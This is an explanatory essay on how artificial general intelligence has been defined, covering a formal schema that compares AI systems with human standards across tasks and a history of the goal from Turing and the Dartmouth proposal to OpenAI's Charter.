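# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: matching humans on every cognitive task, including AI research

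## What does it mean for a program to match humans on every cognitive task?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks. These are tasks whose outcome depends on thinking rather than on bodily strength or skill, such as writing, programming and analysing data. Several companies say they are trying to build AGI, and the goal is decades older than the term.

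AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, a system built or trained for one kind of task. The standard example is a chess program. The best ones beat every human player, but they cannot play draughts or follow a recipe until a programmer rewrites them. A person who has never played chess can learn the rules in an afternoon, cook from an unfamiliar recipe, and contest a parking fine. She will lose to the chess program every time, but she has the generality it lacks. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn, as distinct from how well it does them.

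Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are not narrow in this sense, since they can play chess, adapt a recipe and draft an appeal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, classifies such systems as general-purpose AI, which means only that they can perform a variety of tasks. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warns against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI. The definition of general-purpose AI includes no human standard, so a system that does a thousand things badly would be general-purpose without being AGI.

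Human-level AI is a common synonym for AGI that emphasises how well the system performs. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use it for the abilities of one individual and distinguish it from "economy-level AI", which covers the specialised skills of a whole workforce. A related term, superintelligence, means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition in similar words in *FAQ*, describing an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field".

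*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and people are indeed very bad at some tasks, such as multiplying hundred-digit numbers. I think this is a fair objection to the word "general", but a weaker one to the idea of matching humans, which requires only some account of what humans can do.

### The definition as a schema

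Most definitions of AGI fit a single sentence with the blanks filled in differently:

A system *s* qualifies if its performance *P*(*s*, *t*) is at least as high as the human benchmark *h*(*t*) on every task *t* in a task set *T*, within stated limits of time, cost and help.

The letter *s* stands for the whole system under test, including anything its developers have attached to the underlying model, such as a web browser or a calculator. The same model may therefore pass with its tools and fail without them.

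A task, *t*, is a situation plus a rule for scoring what happens in it. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) includes the scoring rule in its formal definition of a task. Nobody can pass or fail at "argue a case" until we add such a rule, for example that a letter must persuade the council to cancel the fine. The task set *T* contains all the tasks that count.

*P*(*s*, *t*) is the performance of system *s* on task *t*. It is usually the share of attempts that succeed, since AI systems often give different answers to the same question. The human standard, *h*(*t*), is the score that a chosen person or group gets on the same task. This standard varies by task and is often well short of perfect, so a system can meet it while making many mistakes.

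Limits on resources and outside help are an important part of the comparison. A system has not matched a woman who wrote her parking appeal in an evening if it needs a month and a million dollars of computing to write one, or a lawyer to correct every draft. Majumdar lists limits on computing power, memory, number of attempts, clock time and calls to outside tools. The human side needs limits too, because a person can do more with a search engine than with only a pencil.

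Some invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Each is the number of successes in 100 attempts.

| Task *t* | Human standard *h*(*t*) | Chess program | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a club player | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Adapt a recipe safely for a guest with a nut allergy | 95 | 0 | 99 |
| Persuade the council to cancel a parking fine | 40 | 0 | 38 |

The chess program does not qualify. The assistant has a higher average than the human, 69 to 62, and beats the human at two of the three tasks. It still does not qualify, because it scores 38 on the remaining task and the human scores 40.

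### Five choices the schema leaves open

According to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, most working definitions have roughly this form, and the disputes are about what it leaves out, such as whether the system needs a body, whether it must learn from as few examples as a person does, and whether replacing paid workers is the right test. Five of these open choices account for most of the differences between definitions.

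One question is whose performance sets *h*. In chess, it could be a beginner, a club player or the world champion, and a program might well match the beginner but lose to the champion. Authors disagree about whom to choose, and Majumdar objects that "human" picks out no definite standard at all, because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and available tools. Taking the best person at each task would set a standard that no living person meets across all tasks.

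Another question is what goes into *T*. Cooking from a recipe involves reading, timing and working out what could replace a missing ingredient, but it also involves chopping onions. A system without hands can be tested on cooking only if *T* includes just the thinking and leaves out the physical work.

Whether a program matches humans on a task can also depend on whether it may learn the task first. Suppose a family invents a card game, and an AI system that has never seen it loses its first ten rounds but then plays as well as the family. The system passes only if practice is allowed, in which case someone has to decide how many practice rounds are fair.

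Whether a program matches humans also depends on whether the definition includes agency, the ability to choose and carry out steps towards a goal over time with little supervision. A person organising a reunion for forty relatives books the hall, chases the cousins who have not replied and moves the date when the hall floods. One AI system might write each of the necessary emails perfectly on request but do nothing in between, while another might take a single instruction and carry on for three weeks. The first system matches the person only if the definition does not include agency.

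The last choice is whether *T* includes AI research, the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Suppose a system could do the thinking part of any accountant's, translator's or lawyer's job but could not find a better way to train an AI system. It would be AGI only if *T* excluded AI research. Taken literally, "every cognitive task" includes AI research, since people do it by thinking. AI research is also an unusual task because a system that matched humans at it could help build its own successor.

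Adding AI research to *T* matters only if the person who sets the standard is good at it. A typical adult cannot do AI research, so if that adult sets the standard, *h*(*t*) for AI research is close to zero and adding it changes almost nothing.

Even with two options for each choice, the schema yields 32 different definitions, and an author could sum up any of them as "matches humans on cognitive tasks", so people probably misunderstand each other. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differing definitions. They also report that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

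### Every task, or most of them

In the schema, "every" means that a single failed task disqualifies the system, so excellent chess play cannot make up for failure at parking appeals. Adding a task to *T* can make the standard harder to meet but never easier.

Some critics think "every" makes the definition impossible to meet. Majumdar points out that a system that can solve any problem would have to solve ones that no program can solve in general, such as telling whether any given program will ever stop running. That correctly rules out "can solve any problem" as a definition, but I do not think it rules out the schema, which compares the system with people. People cannot solve the stopping problem in general either, so *h*(*t*) for that task is low.

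The practical difficulty is that AI systems and people are good at different things. Researchers call current systems "jagged" because the same system can do well on hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for these basic failures with short questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one model on a test panel got wrong. The set has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure, the average for those five models fell to 85.8%.

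The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated in a small number of questions that it missed repeatedly. It got about 2% of the questions wrong on all four of four tries. Under an "every task" standard, these repeated errors are worse than random ones because trying again does not help.

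The researchers picked the questions because models got them wrong, so the results do not measure how common such failures are in ordinary use. People made mistakes too. The researchers had already removed any question that fewer than three out of four people solved, and a person working alone with pen and paper still got only 90.8% of the 136 original questions right. So on a plain average, the best models probably score higher than a single person on a test of things people find easy.

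But the schema does not use an average, so it matters more which kinds of question were hard. Across 19 kinds, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest kinds for people and among the hardest for models. A system with strengths and weaknesses so unlike ours has to be far above the human level on most tasks before it reaches that level on its worst one. By the time it matches humans on every task, it may look much more like a superintelligence than like a human colleague.

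Perhaps for this reason, few authors require a program to match humans on every task. Surveys of AI researchers nominally do, since their questions are about high-level machine intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues explain as machines outperforming humans at every task. Their own definition requires only "most economically valuable work". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write "most cognitive work", and add that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent to theirs. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has said "pretty much any cognitive task". These differences in wording are significant. On the five-step scale of generality in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which starts from mastery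 of a single game, a system that can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains is at step four, and step five requires the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

Weakening "every" to "most" means that somebody has to count the tasks, whereas under "every" a single failure disqualifies a system. "Most" could mean most kinds of task, most of the hours people spend thinking, or most of what employers pay for, and a system might pass on one count and fail on another. Majumdar's formal treatment makes the counting explicit. Fitted to the schema, it gives each task a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and sets a tolerance δ. A system qualifies if the tasks on which it meets the human standard have a total weight of at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, it may fail on tasks that carry up to 5% of the weight. "Virtually all" corresponds to a small δ, and a bare "most" to a δ just under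 one half.

Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can take away a property of this kind. In the simple version above, a system whose failures carry exactly 5% of the weight qualifies, but it stops qualifying if any more weight is moved onto the tasks it fails. A system whose failures carry only 1% can tolerate a larger change, so the result matters mainly for systems close to the 5% limit, which are also the ones people will argue about.

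If a definition loosely requires "most" tasks, a system can also meet it while lacking an ability. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten areas of ability, each worth ten points. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, which is most of the marks, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not call it AGI because they still required every ability. They made that standard manageable by using a fixed list of tests, on which only 100% counts as AGI.

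## How did the founders of AI describe the goal?

Researchers have listed tasks for thinking machines since the field began. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested tasks that would suit a machine with a brain but hardly any body: playing games such as chess and bridge, learning and translating languages, cryptography, and mathematics. He did not say how well the machine should do any of them.

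Turing did set a standard for a small chess experiment at the end of the report. A poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a program written on paper, which a third person carries out by hand. The first player has to guess which opponent it is. Turing had tried something like this and thought the guess could be quite difficult. In the terms of the schema, the set of tasks contained only chess, and the human standard was a poor player.

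### Conversation as a stand-in for all thought

Two years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced chess with conversation. In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Taken literally, this compares the machine with a man at passing for a woman. Later in the paper Turing had the machine compete against a man instead of a woman, and in the usual version today a machine and a person each try to seem human.

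The interrogator chooses the tasks by choosing what to ask. Turing thought that questions could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his examples are a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The programmer cannot know which field will come up, so a program that only plays chess fails as soon as the interrogator asks about anything else. The answers are typed so that appearance and physical ability don't count, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty competition or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

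A conversation tests only some of the fields, however, and the machine can decline to answer, as people do. When Turing's imaginary interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the reply is "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Plenty of people would say the same, so a machine could play the game well without being able to write poetry. It would fail an "every task" definition if the human standard for poetry were set by people who can write it.

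The game also differs from the schema when a machine is better than people. In the schema, a higher score always counts as a pass, but in the imitation game instant arithmetic would reveal the machine. Turing's imaginary witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100, presumably on purpose. Turing accepted that a machine might lose because it thinks in a way quite unlike a man's, so losing would not show that it can't think. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not worry anyone if a machine does play well, since playing well would still be evidence of thinking.

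Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Guessing would give 50%, so he expected that people could still usually identify the machine. He meant this only as a forecast, though later writers have often treated a 30% rate of wrong identifications as the pass mark.

Near the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing hoped that machines would one day "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". This goal is much closer to the modern idea of AGI than his imitation game is, because it covers every cognitive field, although he did not say which men the machines would compete with.

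### Educating a child machine

Turing also had a plan for building such a machine. He guessed that a good player of the imitation game would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to discard any work, and he wanted a faster method.

Turing proposed to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then to educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that this would make it easy to program. He didn't expect the first attempt to produce a good child program, so an experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause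 of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it.

Turing proposed teaching a child machine partly through rewards and punishments, but he thought this would be slow. A pupil taught only this way learns no more than the number of rewards and punishments can convey, so he also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a language. He had already taught one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for this to count as a real success. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil.

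The child machine would at first fail any test of adult performance, and its value would lie in what it could learn. Early AI mostly aimed at performance instead. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983), one of the field's founders, listed performance versus learning among the disputes that separated AI from pattern recognition research between 1955 and 1965. He also noticed that sceptics kept changing which ability they denied to machines: first purpose in the 1940s, then intelligence in the 1950s. Once programs began to solve problems in the 1960s, some people said that machines could never really learn.

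### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from an August 1955 proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funding for ten men to study the subject for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They based the project on a conjecture: people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning", and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

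The conjecture is weaker than a claim about AGI, despite the word "every". It would be true if a different program simulated each feature of intelligence, with one translating, another proving theorems, and so on, even if no machine could do more than one of these things. AGI requires one system with all the features, and the proposal doesn't claim that anyone could combine them. It also sets no human standard beyond mentioning problems "now reserved for humans".

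The proposal lists seven topics:

1. how to program existing computers to make full use of their capacity
2. how to get a computer to use language
3. how networks of artificial neurons could form concepts
4. how to measure the efficiency of a calculation
5. self-improvement
6. how machines could form abstractions from sensory and other data
7. whether creative thinking is competent thinking plus some well-guided randomness

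These topics form a research agenda rather than a task set, since several are about computers and not anything people do. On the first topic, McCarthy and colleagues held, as Turing had, that the main obstacle was a lack of good programs rather than a lack of machine capacity. They were also less optimistic than their reputation suggests. They expected a summer's work to produce a "significant advance" on one or more problems, and did not promise a thinking machine.

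The fifth topic, self-improvement, takes up only three sentences. McCarthy and colleagues thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some existing schemes for this deserved more study, and that researchers could also study the question abstractly. They did not say what they meant by improvement. The term could cover both a draughts program that adjusts its play after each defeat and a program that designs a better successor, but only the second would be doing AI research. In Turing's plan, a human experimenter redesigned the machine. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could itself design better machines than people can.

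### "Any work a man can do"

Allen Newell and the social scientist Herbert Simon had written some of the first programs that could prove theorems, and they made much bolder claims. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is a speech that Simon gave in November 1957 at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production and transport. He said that thinking machines already existed, and that in the "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would become "coextensive" with the range to which people had applied their minds.

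This set of tasks covers everything that anyone has ever thought about, including AI research, which Simon and Newell were already doing. But a program can "handle" a problem badly, so the word does not imply any level of skill. Simon and Newell set much higher standards elsewhere in the speech, where they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. It took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning chess champion in a match.

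Simon meant the word "think" literally. When the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein described the comparison between mind and computer as a metaphor, he objected. He regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, as much theories as the equations of physics are. He thought the machine should match the human mind and the program should also explain it.

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". This changes the set of tasks from problems to jobs, including physical ones such as digging a ditch. The human standard is "a man", presumably one who is competent at the job. Simon was predicting technical capability, and he still expected people to keep some kinds of work in which they had an economic advantage.

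### How the General Problem Solver worked

Simon's confidence rested partly on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that he, Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw began in 1957. Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program looked for a difference between the present situation and the goal, and then for an action that would reduce the difference. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal.

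A small version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. It has three pegs, with a small disk on top of a large one on the left peg. The aim is to move both disks to the right peg, one at a time, without ever putting the large disk on the small one.

GPS cannot start until a person has supplied five things, which Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, later set out. For this puzzle they are:

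- a description of the goal: both disks on the right peg
- terms for describing any position: which disk is on which peg
- the possible actions, with their conditions: move a disk if nothing is on top of it and no smaller disk is on the peg it is going to
- the differences that matter, with a test for each: the large disk is on the wrong peg, or the small disk is
- a table that connects each difference to an action that could remove it: if a disk is on the wrong peg, move that disk

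The person can also rank the differences by difficulty, and here the large disk comes first. The program then proceeds as follows.

1. GPS compares the starting position with the goal and finds that both disks are on the wrong peg. It begins with the large one.
2. It looks up this difference in the table and tries to move the large disk to the right peg.
3. The small disk is in the way. GPS adds a new goal, which is a position where the large disk can move.
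4. In such a position the small disk can be on neither the left peg nor the right one. GPS moves it to the middle.
5. GPS goes back to the postponed move and puts the large disk on the right peg.
6. It compares the position with the original goal again, finds only the small disk out of place, and moves it to the right peg.

In the fourth step, GPS moves the small disk to a peg where it does not belong, because it has determined that the large disk can move to the right peg only if the small one is out of the way. A program that simply put disks where they belonged would start by moving the small disk to the right peg, where it would block the large one.

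The program was general in the sense that its core contained no information about disks or pegs. Given a different description, the same core could work on a proof in logic or the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat. Newell and his student George Ernst eventually got it to solve eleven kinds of problem, including some in calculus. That is not many compared with the range Simon had spoken of in 1957, and a person had to prepare each kind. Describing a new task to the program was hard enough to be a research subject of its own, which Ernst and Newell (1967) took up in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*.

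Ordinary problems do not come with the five things. Simon's example is an architect designing a house. The architect has no definite test for a good design at the start, and nobody could list in advance every structure and material to consider, which for Simon include ice and camel hides. Plans and models also predict the finished building imperfectly. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright presumably did not intend them to.

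Similarly, before GPS could contest the parking fine, someone would have to list every move open to the driver and how each would affect the council. Most of the work in contesting the fine is thinking of a move such as photographing the overgrown hedge in front of the sign, and GPS could use that idea only if it were already on the list.

Simon accepted much of this. He came close to saying that there are no well-structured problems, only messy ones that somebody has tidied up for a problem solver. But he denied that machines would need new kinds of methods to handle messy problems, and he rejected the idea that whoever does the tidying has solved the problem. He and Newell argued that if this were true, someone given several puzzles of the same type would find only the first one difficult, since the tidying would already be done for the rest. This is a good reply to the claim that GPS did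 nothing, but it does not show that a machine could do the tidying, which GPS could not.

Other researchers had similar complaints. Newell describes a period from 1965 to 1975 when the field turned from "power" to "generality". The famous early programs had each done one difficult, well-defined task, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and none could do the many trivial things that people call common sense. Researchers therefore began to study very easy problems. In a typical one, a monkey has to work out how to reach some bananas. They based it on tasks that a chimpanzee called Sultan had solved for the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, so the standard for this problem was what a chimpanzee could do.

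### A forecast in *Life* and the Lighthill report

In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. According to the quotation, the machine could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers.

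According to Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, Minsky held that the reporter, Brad Darrach, had misquoted him. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky expected, but it shows what *Life*'s readers read about the goal. It is unusually complete as a definition because it includes both a human standard, the average person, and a handful of example tasks, two of which require a body.

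Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill whether AI research deserved public money, and published his survey in 1973. Lighthill approved of automating particular jobs and of using computers to model the nervous system. He doubted the work between these two areas, which he called "building robots" and which included most attempts at general-purpose machines.

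His main argument was that programs succeeded when their builders had given them a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. General methods ran into what he and others called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. A problem with ten possible moves at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ sequences of moves. A computer checking a million a second would need about three million years to try them all.

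The BBC then broadcast a debate in which Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. His opponents were the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, another author of the Dartmouth proposal. In a review of the report, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main work, which was to study problem solving for its own sake, whether or not the results were useful or resembled a brain. He also pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Means-ends analysis, for example, is a way to avoid trying every sequence of steps.

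McCarthy was right that general intelligence is legitimate to study, but this did not show that anyone was close to building it. Lighthill was largely right about the state of the programs, and Simon and Newell's own accounts support him. According to Newell, attention had moved by 1975 to expert systems, which relied on extensive knowledge of one subject. Lighthill's conclusion has held up less well than his observations, since a single chatbot can now play chess, translate and prove theorems.

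### General intelligent action and strong AI

Newell and Simon (1976) gave the founders' most careful statement of the goal in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, three years after Lighthill's report. They were mainly interested in what kind of machine could be intelligent, and their answer was a physical symbol system. Such a machine holds physical patterns, called symbols, that it can combine into larger expressions, and it has processes that create, change, copy and destroy these expressions. The expressions can stand for objects in the world or for processes that the machine can carry out. An ordinary computer is one example of a physical symbol system.

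Newell and Simon proposed that a symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false.

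To state the hypothesis, they had to define general intelligent action, and their definition is useful whether or not the hypothesis is true. They meant the same scope of intelligence that humans show in their actions. A system has it if, in any real situation, it can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

This definition already contains most of the schema. It covers any real situation, not only mental work, and it explicitly limits resources. It also includes a form of agency, since the system has ends and acts on them. The human standard is the least definite part. "Scope" describes how many kinds of situation people can deal with, not how well they do it, and Newell and Simon were describing human beings in general, not an average person or an expert.

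Many people now use "strong AI" for the same goal, but the philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things, so that its program also explains human thought. He counted Newell and Simon among the supporters of this view. He rejected it, but had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

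Searle used the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the shapes and pass back other shapes, which are excellent answers. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands none of the conversation.

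Searle's definition of strong AI does not depend on the range of tasks a program can do. His main example was a program by the Yale researcher Roger Schank that answered questions about very short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant without paying had eaten his burnt hamburger. If the program had really understood the stories, strong AI would have been true of it, even though it could do almost nothing else. Searle also mocked McCarthy's remark that even a thermostat has beliefs. If a thermostat did have beliefs, it would have a mind of sorts despite performing only one task.

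A system could also be AGI without having a mind in Searle's sense. With a good enough rule book, the man in the room could answer every question on any subject as well as a native speaker and still understand nothing. Searle's argument assumes that the answers are perfect, but he came to look like a sceptic about what computers would be able to do when later writers, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used "strong AI" to mean machines with the full range of human intelligence.

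## How did AGI become the field's stated goal, and should it be?

By the 1990s, most AI researchers had stopped trying to build a machine that could do whatever people can do. They worked on separate problems, such as recognising speech or finding faults in engines, and a good program for one problem was usually no help with another. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described this as a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which are highly skilled in only one area. He thought the field would soon return to general programs, which would use performance programs as tools, much as people do. Today's chatbots do something like this when they use a calculator to do a sum.

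Performance programs could beat the best people. In 2011 IBM's Watson defeated two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though it got wrong a question about Chicago's airports that regular air travellers could have answered. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, write that moving Watson's technology to insurance or a call centre would have taken a lot of reprogramming. They compare this to a person needing brain surgery before each new kind of task.

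John McCarthy, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, thought many of his colleagues had also changed the definition of AI to fit what they were doing. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he blamed slow progress and the demand for useful applications. Some of the new definitions ruled out human-level AI because they left parts of the job to people. In particular, researchers settled for what he called a "bounded informatic situation", where somebody has already decided which facts matter. The General Problem Solver had worked only in such situations.

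"Artificial intelligence" therefore no longer meant the founders' goal, and anyone who still held that goal needed another term for it. They also faced ridicule. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that if you talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase" (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*).

### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed measuring progress towards the old goal by replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs have to do the jobs people ordinarily do. The score is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal at length.

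He took a sample of 22 jobs from an American employment website. They include paralegal, geographer, computer programmer and marriage counsellor, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and at least six other mostly physical jobs, so the test covers much more than cognitive tasks. The human standard is fairly low, since "acceptably" suggests a worker an employer would keep on, not the best in the trade. Unlike an "every task" definition, the test gives partial credit, so machines that could do 11 of the 22 jobs would score 50%.

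Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He would ask them what they thought human-level AI meant, and add, "After all, humans do all of those things." But the test compares machines with a whole workforce, because no single human does all of them. A geographer, for example, can't usually repair small engines.

He also changed the test to ask whether machines could do a job, not whether an employer has automated it. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a Californian research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives part of his reason: many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. A machine that could make excellent buggy whips should still get credit for that ability, even if nobody wants them.

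The employment test measures automation rather than generality, because twenty-two separate programs, each built for one job, would get a perfect score. Nilsson wanted researchers to pass it with "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Such a system would start with a minimal but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning.

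This is close to Turing's plan to educate a child machine, and its appeal is mostly practical. A builder of special-purpose systems has to start again for each job, and again when the job changes, whereas a teachable system working as a paralegal could learn a new law by reading it. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's aim because they doubted that anyone could agree on a detailed measure of general intelligence when people's abilities vary so much.

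### A paper about war

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. His main subject was the assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. Gubrud calculated that if assemblers doubled in number about every fifteen minutes, a country that started one doubling late would face roughly twice as many weapons as it had, so each side would feel pressure to start first.

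Gubrud brought in AI because people had always slowed such races down. They get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight in senseless wars. A military that no longer needed their brains could build weapons and attack without delay. He gave the kind of AI he had in mind a definition with three conditions:

- it is at least as complex and as fast as a human brain
- it can acquire general knowledge and reason with it
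- people can use it in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence

The last condition sets the tasks, and Gubrud's examples are running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. The first condition describes the machine itself and has no counterpart in the schema. A simple machine that did all these tasks would fail Gubrud's definition. This seems odd, since he also wrote that what matters is whether the system can replace human brains in these tasks. He did not require it to be conscious or to resemble a brain.

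His definition has no upper limit, and he doubted that AI would even pause at the human level. He argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably still surpass people, because it would not tire, could be connected directly to fast calculators and databases, and could be copied without each copy needing a twenty-year education. He also mentioned the idea that such systems might engineer their own improvements, and worried about what would happen if they were at war with each other at the time.

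### From "Real AI" to AGI

Hardly any AI researchers noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term was coined again about five years later. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. They had provisionally titled it "Real AI", but Goertzel knew this was too controversial, presumably because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

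Goertzel did not love the term "artificial general intelligence" but liked the alternatives less. Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that term implied that other people's systems were weak. This seemed needlessly rude when one of them was Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for Searle's quite different idea.

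He found fault with all three words of the new term too. Nobody was sure what "intelligence" meant, "artificial" suggested a mere tool, and no real system can be completely general. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has since said the same about the generality of human beings. In its favour, the term resembled "AI", and "general intelligence" recalled the *g* factor, a statistical quantity psychologists use to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others.

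Springer published *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007. Goertzel gives the year as 2005, but *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) also dates his popularising of the term to 2007. The term had a small following by then. Goertzel and others held a workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference began in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel eventually learned of Gubrud's paper, and the two men met at one of the conferences.

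### DeepMind and OpenAI

Legg took the idea into industry. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company four years later. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes DeepMind's long-term aim to "solve intelligence" by developing "more general and capable problem-solving systems", known as AGI. This aim has no defined endpoint, since it does not specify how general or capable the systems have to be.

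OpenAI did more than any other organisation to define when AGI would be achieved. Its launch announcement in December 2015 used the term "human-level AI". Its Charter of April 2018, a statement of principles, made AGI the company's mission and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Most parts of this definition differ from "matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks". "Highly autonomous" requires agency, and "outperform" sets a higher standard than "matches". The tasks are those with economic value, with no exception for physical ones, and the systems have to outperform humans at only "most" of them. The Charter does not say which humans, and it does not mention generality. "Systems" is plural, so a large enough collection of specialised machines might qualify, just as it might pass Nilsson's test.

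The Charter's definition resembles the employment test in other ways, though OpenAI did not credit Nilsson and may not have had him in mind. Both measure AI by its effect on work, which makes sense for anyone who mainly wants to know when society is about to change. Both also leave out unpaid work, so they may not count raising a child when a parent does it rather than a nanny.

A measure based on economic value can also change as machines improve. If a system translates contracts for almost nothing, the price of translation will soon fall to almost nothing, and translation will make up very little of the economically valuable work. A system that did this to many jobs could therefore fail to qualify as AGI, because the work it did well would no longer be worth much. OpenAI presumably meant work that was valuable before the system arrived, but the Charter does not say so.

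### The drift towards superintelligence

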